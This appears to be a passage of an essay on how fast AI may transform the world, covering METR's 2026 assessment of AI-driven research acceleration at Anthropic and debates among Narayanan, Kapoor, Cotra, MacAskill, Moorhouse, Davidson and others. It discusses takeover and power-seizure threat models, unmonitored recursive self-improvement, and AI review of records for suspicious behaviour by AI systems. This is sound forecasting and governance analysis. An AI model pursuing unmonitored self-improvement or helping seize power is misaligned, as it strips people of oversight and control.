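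The review also came out 16 weeks after the date it assessed. By then, METR had separately found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, as AP (2026) reported. At that pace, 16 weeks of progress would have taken more than seven months a year earlier.

Anthropic largely accepted METR's account. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research by an amount that was hard to determine. He acknowledged that Anthropic's redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That may well be true, but the public still has to rely on METR's word.

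Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. In a filing on 26 October, it warned investors that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In another filing a week later, it added that this had already occurred. On 9 November it said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain about this. The next day it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

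Under the policy, meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. The company planned to record critical development work and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also planned to do more security research and test its models' alignment more systematically. The same month, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. In the filing, Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when, so outsiders could not tell how much warning the threshold had given.

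## 2025: the dispute over preparing for superintelligence

Faster research inside a company like Anthropic changes life elsewhere only when people use the results. In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that this would take decades. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expected AI to transform the economy eventually, but by "normal" they meant that people would adopt it slowly, keep control of it and have time to adjust.

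Their case against planning for superintelligence goes roughly like this:

1. AI helps or harms people mainly when they use it, rather than when a laboratory develops it.
2. Before people can use a new method widely, companies have to build products from it and organisations have to change how they work.
3. These steps took decades with electricity and computers, for reasons that also apply to AI.
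4. So the effects will be gradual even if the methods improve suddenly.
5. People can therefore prepare for each stage once the one before it arrives, and picturing anything later is neither necessary nor useful.

Andrew Ng had said that the danger was far away. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no date for advanced AI. They in effect claimed that the warning time, *W*, is long regardless of the time left, *T*.

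### From a new method to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish progress in methods, applications and adoption. Narayanan's slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, use programming as an example. Language models are a new method, an AI code editor is an application, and adoption starts when individuals use AI to create simple apps. Test scores mostly measure progress in methods. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam tests knowledge of the law, and much of a lawyer's work is making judgements that have no answer key.

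Safety concerns slow adoption wherever mistakes can cause serious harm. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the good test results partly reflected diagnoses doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most still used statistical methods that were decades old.

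Organisations also have to rearrange their work. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned whole buildings around production lines and changed how they trained and managed workers.

Some skills take a long time to develop because AI has to learn them in the real world. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human within hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar feedback loop, in which better cars could drive in more places and collect more data. But the process took over two decades because a mistake on a real road can kill someone.

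Adoption can also look faster than it is. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Even if AI made each of those hours 25% more productive, overall labour productivity would rise by less than 1%.

Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds even if methods improve arbitrarily fast. In a later guide to the essay, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they found it strange that disappointment with GPT-5 had brought them new supporters. They also doubted that methods would suddenly take off. Because developers already use AI heavily in their research, Narayanan and Kapoor expected its share of the work to keep rising, with no single moment when self-improvement begins.

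They didn't expect AI to take over the economy at a single moment either, because once machines can do a task cheaply, it loses much of its value and people move to work that machines can't yet do. In a follow-up essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, they wrote that if a company announced it had built AGI, businesses and governments would have no reason to act on the news.

### Preparing for shocks without predicting them

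Narayanan and Kapoor did want governments to prepare, and recommended "resilience", which means acting before harm occurs so that a shock does less damage. Their measures include early warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, more technical experts in government and better defences against cyberattacks. They call most of these policies "no regret" because the policies would help however AI develops.

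They opposed "nonproliferation", which means limiting how many people have powerful AI, for example by requiring licences or banning open models. Such limits are hard to enforce because many organisations already know how to build capable models. If a few companies supply everyone, a flaw in one model also affects thousands of products.

Narayanan later added that nonproliferation could itself cause a sudden failure, the kind of cliff it is meant to avoid. Defenders can practise on weak models if those spread first, and improve as the models do. But if the limits hold for years and then fail, the first model to spread may be a very strong one that nobody has practised against. The objection is serious, but it assumes that people would survive the early attacks and that defenders could keep up.

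In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also reject calculations that multiply the harm of a catastrophe by its probability. They think nobody has a sound basis for the probability, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model. They add that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out that their argument doesn't apply to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

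The point about freedom is a good one, and it doesn't depend on the odds of a sudden path. But a government that waits is still acting on an assumption about those odds, even if it never estimates them. In the earlier example, preparing was worthwhile if a sudden path was more than 2.5% likely, so a government that waits is acting as if the probability is lower.

In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor warned that governments that don't invest heavily in resilience will eventually be forced into more burdensome and less effective measures. This is an argument for starting early, so their disagreement with people who fear a cliff is largely about which preparations to make.

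### The fastest users

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argued that they had looked at the most cautious users of AI, when the boldest would set the pace. Hospitals were slow to adopt complicated prediction tools, but one study found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions. Another found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

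These figures don't refute the point about working hours, because they may count someone who uses AI once a month as a user. But the group's main argument doesn't depend on wide adoption. They worry most about use by AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can put a new model to work on its own research as soon as it is ready, without retraining a profession or rebuilding a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor had explicitly left military AI out of their analysis.

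The group also disputed that learning in the real world has to be slow. Some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, so learning to drive doesn't have to take twenty years. The comparison is a little unfair, because a teenager has already spent years learning how objects and people move, but it still shows that the amount of data current AI systems need is not a fixed limit.

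They thought some basic preparation would be worthwhile even if the crisis were 50 to 100 years away, which was their guess at what Narayanan and Kapoor believed. They gave the example of antibiotics, which doctors overprescribed for decades and which no longer work against some bacteria. They accepted that distant risks are harder to prevent, but thought that trying still had some value.

### Change that builds up inside AI companies

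In the month the essay appeared, Narayanan discussed it with Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy, in a conversation published in the magazine Asterisk as *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Cotra described a world in which companies must leave all their decisions to AI because their competitors do, and human chief executives are in charge in name only. Narayanan said we were "definitely headed for that world", but he wasn't sure it was a safety risk. He compared it to companies' dependence on the internet and expected the change to take decades. He thought it was premature to ask what happens when AI runs companies completely.

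He also thought nobody could usefully answer the question yet. He said people in the 1760s might usefully have thought about what an industrial world would be like, but they couldn't have predicted electricity or computers. He considered AI-run companies similarly unpredictable.

This comparison is reassuring only if change is slow. Nobody in the 1760s had to foresee power stations, because later generations had decades to get used to them. If electricity and computers had arrived within ten years, people would have been just as ignorant, with far less time to learn. So the claim that planning is futile supports waiting only if adoption is also slow.

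Cotra expected the change to take perhaps a few years and to happen mostly inside AI companies. She thought companies might put most of their effort into AI that speeds up research on AI and computer chips, and release only the products they need to keep investors interested. They would have little reason to perfect an unreliable personal assistant now if a much better model would make the job easy later.

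Suppose a company's internal models double in capability every six months, while its public products improve by 20% a year. After three years, the internal models are 64 times as capable as at the start, and the products are about 1.7 times as capable. If the company then releases its best model, the capability available to the public jumps about 37-fold. This looks like a cliff to everyone outside the company, even though its staff have seen steady progress.

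Narayanan thought this was unlikely because AI would have to learn many skills through real-world use. He also thought products had already taken companies more effort than they had hoped.

Cotra replied that his question was when AI would have replaced people in every job, which depends on the slowest adopters, whereas hers was where the first explosive consequences would appear. Suppose 999 of 1,000 organisations take twenty years to adopt a new AI system and one adopts it in a week. The economy will change slowly, but if the fast adopter is a criminal gang, the other 999 may have only a week to improve their defences.

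### What would change Narayanan's mind

Cotra asked why Narayanan expected plenty of warning. He said he thought progress would be continuous by default, and that people could make it more so by measuring the right things. If progress were not continuous, he said, arguing for costly precautions would be like arguing that "aliens might land here tomorrow without warning". He thought anyone who wanted such precautions should be able to name a real-world indicator that others could track.

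Stuart Russell and Scott Alexander had both used approaching aliens to argue for preparing for superintelligence. Russell's aliens had sent an email and Alexander's had a visible starship, but Narayanan's gave no sign. AI is somewhere in between, because companies openly say they are trying to build superintelligence, but outsiders can't easily see how far they have got.

Cotra then proposed something to watch. She imagined full access to AI companies' internal records, including their experiments on how much AI helps employees. Suppose these showed AI systems quickly gaining authority, leading teams, deciding what to buy and moving large sums of money. Narayanan said this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views. He named or accepted several other observations that would move him:

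- an AI agent that reliably did a job such as shopping or planning a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell
- a practical skill, such as driving or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, that an AI had learned mostly in a laboratory
- a general personal assistant in 2025 or 2026 that could send emails and book flights well enough for him to want to use it
- signs that more capable AI was helping computer attackers more than defenders, which might show that there was a level at which developers should slow down

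The list is valuable because people who advise waiting seldom say what would persuade them that it is time to act. But several of these signs would appear only once the change was well under way, when it might be too late to pass a law.

Cotra and Narayanan also discussed what to do if a warning came late. Cotra imagined a trial in which AI guided ordinary high-school students through making smallpox. Narayanan would have preferred to control the materials, but accepted that some kind of pause could be justified if the evidence was strong and no open model was as capable. Cotra pointed out that people who got this result in 2027 might wish they had restricted open models in 2025. Narayanan saw some value in having that option, but thought the benefits had not been shown to justify the downsides.

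They did agree about transparency. Narayanan strongly supported access to the kind of records Cotra had described, since it would restrict companies far less than limits on open models would. In November 2025 Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article by Kapoor and colleagues from the AI 2027 and "normal technology" teams. The teams still disagreed about whether AI would radically transform the world within ten years. But an abstract of the article lists shared recommendations that include independent audits, government capacity to track AI, and preventing recursive self-improvement that nobody is monitoring. The last recommendation directly addresses Cotra's worry.

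*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) found a similar pattern across many more arguments. It used language models to extract arguments about whether AI could end humanity from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, then compared more than 9,000 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments. The two sides seldom disagreed about present facts and mostly differed over forecasts and causal claims. For example, the researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agreed about the current state of AI and that human extinction would be unacceptable. They disagreed about how quickly AI would improve and whether people could recover from its failures, and better measurements could settle at least some of that disagreement.

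### Acting early without expecting a jump

In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that a sudden takeoff was fairly likely, but that their main conclusion, that superintelligence would kill everyone, didn't depend on one. Their case for urgency requires only that AI keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people, so evidence for a slow takeoff would not refute it.

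Proponents of early preparation think one reason to act soon is that AI may have capability thresholds at unknown distances. Crossing one might take only a model three or four times larger, or it might take a new design and a decade of research. The missing piece might be long-term memory, the ability to keep learning, or something nobody has thought of.

Delaying preparation is risky when no one knows how far away the threshold is, even if it is probably not close. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be reached in any of the next 20 years, without warning, and a safeguard takes eight years to prepare. If work starts today, there is a 40% chance that the safeguard will be late. That chance rises to 65% if work starts in five years, and to 100% if it starts only when the threshold is reached.

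Smooth growth can also leave little time to prepare. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to bacteria that double every hour, which take a day or two to become visible and only hours more to cover the dish. If the bacteria fill the dish at hour 48, they cover less than 1% of it at hour 41. Yudkowsky and Soares mock the idea of waiting until AI is slightly better than people at everything, likening it to watching early humans make fire and saying, "Wake me up when they're halfway to the moon."

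But Yudkowsky and Soares set speed aside too quickly. If AI improves over decades and fails in small ways first, people can test safeguards many times, which is what Narayanan was counting on. Speed is irrelevant to the outcome only if those tests wouldn't lead to a solution. Yudkowsky and Soares believe they wouldn't, but the existence of thresholds isn't enough to show that.

### Which problems can wait for better AI

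People who expect superintelligence soon have their own reason to put off most planning. They say only alignment needs work now, because other preparations won't matter if superintelligence is hostile, and if it does what people want, it can solve the remaining problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that this reasoning holds for some problems but not others.

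MacAskill and Moorhouse thought AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimated that the research effort AI could supply was growing about 25-fold a year, because computing power for running models was growing about 2.5-fold and efficiency about tenfold. Human research effort was growing by about 4% a year. Suppose human researchers supply 100 units of effort and AI supplies one. After a year, humans supply 104 and AI 25, and after two years, 108 and 625. AI's share of research effort rises from about 1% to about 85% in those two years, though neither growth rate changes. More effort doesn't bring proportionally more progress, however, and they expected slower gains in fields that need slow or expensive experiments.

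People's decisions would not speed up nearly as much. If the Cuban Missile Crisis had happened ten times faster, it would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had about 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a problem can usually wait if AI that can handle it will arrive before the problem does and the good solutions will still be available by then.

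**Finding new drugs can often wait.** Suppose researchers find two useful drugs a year, and AI that finds 200 a year will arrive in five years. If a charity pays to double the human effort until then, it gets ten extra drugs, as many as the AI would find in about 18 days. The charity still helps patients who need treatment during those five years, but hardly changes which drugs are available afterwards. It might do more good by expanding hospitals' capacity to run clinical trials, since AI can't shorten a two-year trial to a week.

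**Preventing a seizure of power can't wait for better AI, because the danger arises early.** Suppose AI that can help a small group take over a country arrives in 2030, and AI that can reliably help everyone else prevent this arrives in 2032. Anyone relying on the later system would be two years late, and it couldn't undo the takeover because the group would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest spreading data centres and access to the best AI among many parties beforehand, and training AI systems to refuse to help with extreme attempts to gain power.

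**An agreement to share power can't wait, because the opportunity closes.** Suppose the United States and China each have an even chance of building superintelligence first, and the winner gets all the power it brings. They could agree that the winner will give the loser 20%. Assume each country values a share at its square root, so that going from nothing to 20% matters more than going from 80% to everything:

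| Share of power | Value to the country |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 20% | 4.5 |
| 80% | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 |

Without the agreement, each country expects a value of 5. With it, each expects about 6.7, so both should sign. Once one country has won, sharing would cut its value from 10 to 8.9, so it has no reason to agree. The opportunity closes even before the race ends, because with these numbers a country that thinks it has more than about an 81% chance of winning already does better without the agreement.

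The winner could break its promise, and these numbers greatly overstate the value of an agreement that nobody can enforce. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such commitments credible would be very hard, though they hope AI itself could help.

Other opportunities close because institutions change slowly. Politicians and chief executives often stay in their posts for years, so those in charge when superintelligence arrives may have been chosen well before. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last significant one had lasted almost 60 years, so if countries wrote the new rules without AI in mind, those rules might still be in force when AI makes asteroid mining practical.

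Preparing early can also make AI useful sooner. For example, American and British officials in sensitive jobs couldn't easily use the best public models. A government that takes three years to change its security rules may lack good AI advice during the fastest part of the AI transition, even if everyone else has it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse thought much of this work would have little downside if the intelligence explosion never came. That is true of training officials or studying space law, but less true of their suggestion to speed up algorithmic research now. They reasoned that this would leave fewer improvements for AI to find later, making the fastest period of progress less extreme. But speeding up research would also bring the danger closer, and if progress then turned out to be slow, people would have lost preparation time without any benefit.

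They also proposed that governments agree beforehand on a sign that the intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI automating half of machine learning researchers' work. This would address Yudkowsky's complaint that people never agree when an alarm has sounded. But governments would need to have their plans ready before the sign appeared, because they could have little time afterwards. If AI and humans were contributing equally to research and AI's effort kept growing 25-fold a year, AI would be doing about 96% of the work a year later.

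## 2026: measurements of AI speeding up AI research

In 2025 Ajeya Cotra imagined what outsiders might learn from full access to an AI company's internal records. METR got some of this access in 2026, when Anthropic let a small team study its research from the inside. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

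### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's team, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work, but no money. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

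The main public evidence is a series of scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. The index estimates a difficulty for each test and an ability for each model. A model's expected score on a test rises along an S-shaped curve as its ability passes the test's difficulty. Researchers can then compare models that have no tests in common, just as chess ratings compare players who have never met. "Twice as fast" means twice as many points a year on this scale. A point near the top of the scale doesn't necessarily matter as much in practice as a point near the bottom.

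METR compared the period since October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny gives the following results:

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
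| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would be no surprise |

A year at 1.9 times the old pace brings nearly two years of progress, while a year at 1.1 times would put Anthropic only about five weeks ahead of its old trend. METR offered two possible explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

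METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is now moving 1.9 times as fast as before, it would be moving only about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. METR called its guess substantially uncertain, and thought other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

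Outsiders can't check most of this. METR says Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it may not be decisive. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion.

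METR disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising the redactions could lose it access to companies in future. But METR doesn't seem to have found what it expected. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

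### A speed-up that OpenAI had already had

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of short posts that began in 2024. On the public Epoch index, the best models started improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. This change came mainly from OpenAI's models and coincided with the first reasoning models, which developers train by trial and error to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but their rate of improvement doubled in late 2025.

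If AI agents had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the best models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company seems to have doubled its pace once. Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's doubling, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. So nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's doubling shouldn't have come from the same improvement in training, a year later.

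This is a good objection, and it would help to explain why METR's figure falls to 1.4 when other developers are included, since the earlier trend then contains OpenAI's fast period. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule it out, because a better training method can speed up progress without faster growth in compute. METR's 80% guess contradicts it, but Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for that guess. People who trust METR's judgement can give the objection less weight, but there is little public evidence against it.

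### What the companies counted

Anthropic had published some figures of its own in September. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee it, and how the company divides its computing. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic produced the research figure:

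1. It drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, messages and documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 narrow categories at the bottom.
2. Claude investigated how people and AI systems carried out each kind of task.
3. A separate copy of Claude rated each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task roughly means doing most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude didn't do any of the measured work fully autonomously.

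All-or-nothing scoring can make gradual change look like a cliff, as it does in tests of language models, and it may have done so with the rise from 1% to 26% in six months. Suppose Claude counts as leading a task once it does more than half of it. If its share of the work on each of many similar tasks rises from 45% to 55%, all of them start to count as led at once, although Claude is doing only slightly more of each. Claude also rated its own company's use of Claude, which makes the figures harder to trust, and the share of tasks it leads is a poor measure of how fast the whole project moves.

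Figures for code have a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were contributing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that checking the code had become the bottleneck. Under Amdahl's law, the steps that aren't sped up limit the overall gain, as slow experiments do in research.

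Suppose a project takes ten days: six for writing code, two for reviewing it and two for running experiments. If AI makes the writing eight times as fast, the project takes 4.75 days, which is only about 2.1 times as fast. Even if the writing took no time, the project would take four days. Engineers can therefore write eight times as much code per hour while research goes only about twice as fast, and automating many more coding tasks would speed it up little further.

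Some of Anthropic's other results measure skill more directly. According to the technology site Tom's Hardware, Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and vaguest coding tasks in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The gain is large, but the task has a clear score that a computer can check within minutes or hours.

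Employees' own estimates are harder to interpret. After reports that Mythos had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what this would mean. One reading is that the company would do equally well without any AI assistance if its technical staff could fit four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, into every hour. Redwood thought a gain that large very unlikely. METR's criticisms of Anthropic's small staff survey of early 2026 included its coarse questions and framing. METR also cited earlier research showing that people answer such questions inaccurately.

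OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for each day of human work. This figure doesn't measure how much the agents achieved, and OpenAI itself expected overall progress to lag behind such numbers.

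According to OpenAI's November report, agents working without help in October finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. If a project needs one task of each kind, and the two success rates are independent, an agent completes both only about 20% of the time, and someone still has to step in on the other 80% of such projects. The heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day on agents, so OpenAI evidently thought the help was valuable.

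### Tests that models have outgrown

Better measurements could settle some of these arguments, but the best-known measurement was becoming less precise. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 was about 12 hours, but the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that the 95% confidence interval ran from about five hours to 66. If the horizon doubles every four months, that interval covers more than 14 months of progress. METR's David Rein stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

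The interval is so wide because the model solves most of the tasks, and the few that it fails determine the estimate. Suppose a test includes only five very long tasks, and a model has an even chance of solving each. There is a 38% chance that it solves at most one or at least four, which would make it look much weaker or much stronger than it is. Cotra (2026) adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR has often had to guess how long people would need for the longest tasks because it had no measured times.

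In January, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too low, even though the measurements were noisy. Noisy measurements can show that a forecast is too cautious, but they are poor evidence of whether the trend has started to change.

METR tried to fix the problem with longer and more open-ended tasks. Its update of 20 November said that AI capabilities relevant to AI R&D were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Progress on tasks whose results a computer can check remained exponential. But models did much worse on tasks that call for judgement, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. When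 METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A plausible cause of the difference is that developers train models on coding and mathematics by rewarding correct answers, which a computer can recognise automatically. It is much harder to reward a good choice of research direction, because nobody may know for months whether it was good. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on them. If humans still have to choose what to work on, that step could limit how fast everything else goes. But "not one useful test" is an all-or-nothing score, so it gives little idea of how close the models came.

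### From double the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra, who now worked at METR but had neither taken part in the assessment nor seen the redacted evidence, thought many readers would underestimate what a doubled pace implies. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra calculates how much AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves:

1. Effective compute grows with both training compute and the efficiency of algorithms, and the two growth rates add together. If each used to supply half the growth and only the algorithms have sped up, they must now improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms used to supply two thirds, 2.5 times is enough. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
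2. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes that both matter equally, which means that with fixed computing power, progress rises with the square root of labour. Two to three times the progress then takes four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Keeping up the new pace therefore takes even more labour, perhaps ten times as much.

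Ten times the labour means that each researcher has, in effect, ten working days for every day that passes. This differs from having ten times the staff, who would get in each other's way. Cotra notes that Anthropic's employees were informally reporting a gain of about 12 times, which is surprisingly close to ten.

That agreement is only weak support, because METR has criticised such surveys and the answer depends heavily on the second step. If progress rises with labour to the power 0.5, as Cotra assumes, making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast takes about six times the labour. It takes less than four times the labour if the power is 0.7, and 21 times if it is 0.3. Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain.

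Cotra's "naive extrapolation", in which better AI keeps speeding up the researchers who build the next AI, reaches superintelligence within a year. This holds only if METR's estimate is about right, AI is the main cause, and the help from AI keeps growing without hitting a new obstacle.

An invented example shows how much depends on that growth. Suppose a company now makes progress at twice its old pace. On one path, the pace doubles each time its models gain what used to be two years of progress. These gains take 12 months, six months, three months and so on, so infinitely many of them fit into the next two years. On the other path, the pace rises by the same amount after each gain, from two to three to four times the old one. The gains take 12 months, eight months, six months and so on, and there is never an explosion. The two paths are identical for the first 12 months because the pace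 changes only after the first gain.

### Which links in the loop are stronger

Tom Davidson, who had modelled a three-year takeoff in 2023, separated two questions that METR's report had raised. One is how soon AI will be able to do all AI research. The other is whether progress will then keep accelerating even if the supply of computing power stays fixed. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the report is strong evidence for an early date and moderate evidence for continued acceleration. He divides the feedback loop into three links:

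- from more capable AI to more research labour
- from more research labour to more total research effort, which also includes computing power for experiments
- from more total effort to more capable AI

The loop accelerates only if all three are strong enough together. Suppose a company's models have just gained ten points on an index, which took 12 months. In the table below, "work" means how much research the next ten points need compared with the last ten. The numbers are invented:

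| Research labour | Total effort | Work | Time for the next ten points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2 times | 2 times | 12 months |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times | 8 months |
| 9 times | 1.5 times | 2 times | 16 months |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times | 9 months |

In the first row, AI's help exactly makes up for the growing difficulty. In the second, more labour speeds up progress. The third row has as much labour as the second, but researchers spend most of their time waiting for computers, so progress slows. In the last row, new ideas are easier to find.

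Davidson now thinks that more capable AI increases the supply of research labour much more than he had believed. Anthropic's models improved by about as much as they would have in two years at the old rate, and the company's supply of research labour, adjusted for quality, seems to have grown far more than he would have expected from that improvement.

He finds the evidence on computing power less convincing. METR's findings count against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. They don't test the more moderate view that a shortage of computing power would stop the speed-up at several times today's pace. When a company has reached only twice its old pace, it might look exactly the same whether its limit is four times that pace or it has no limit.

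Some algorithms may also work only at large scale. A training method might save nothing on small models but halve the cost of training a model ten times larger than any yet built. Researchers with a fixed stock of computers would never discover its value, however many AI assistants they had. METR found no sign of a serious obstacle in the coming year, and Davidson treats this as slight evidence against the worry. But METR wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several bottlenecks.

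The link from research effort to capability also looks a bit stronger, since something other than AI seems to have helped in late 2025. Davidson points out that people who doubt AI's role should revise their view of this link more. If progress has sped up, and neither AI nor extra hiring and computing explains it, each unit of research must be producing more than expected. This reasoning applies to nostalgebraist's explanation, but a single good training method can raise the return on research once without making the next method easier to find.

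Davidson doesn't consider the evidence overwhelming and thinks it "could still go either way". He expects full automation of AI research to make progress much faster than it is now, even if progress doesn't keep accelerating.

### Limits on how fast anyone can test an idea

Good ideas still have to pass experiments. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, uses this to argue against takeoffs that last between a few minutes and a couple of weeks. In Luuk's model, a researcher picks one idea at a time from a pool and tests it. Intelligence, written β, is the chance of identifying the best idea in the pool. Otherwise the researcher picks at random and succeeds with probability *r*, the share of ideas that are any good. The chance of picking a good idea is therefore

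β + (1 − β)*r*

If half of all ideas are good, a superintelligence with β = 0.9 has a 95% chance of picking a good one and an ordinary researcher with β = 0.1 has a 55% chance, so the superintelligence is only 1.7 times as fast. If 1% are good, the chances are about 90% and 11%, and it is 8.3 times as fast. Its advantage can't exceed a factor of nine (0.9 divided by 0.1), however rare good ideas become.

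This leads to what Luuk calls the fast-takeoff dilemma. Intelligence is a big advantage only when most ideas are bad, but even then progress isn't rapid if each test takes a long time. Suppose 1% of ideas are good and a test takes 100 days. The ordinary researcher needs about two and a half years for each success and the superintelligence about 111 days. If a test takes an hour, the superintelligence needs about 67 minutes. In Luuk's simulations, even a researcher who always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time when tests were slow and 9.4 when they were about a hundred times faster.

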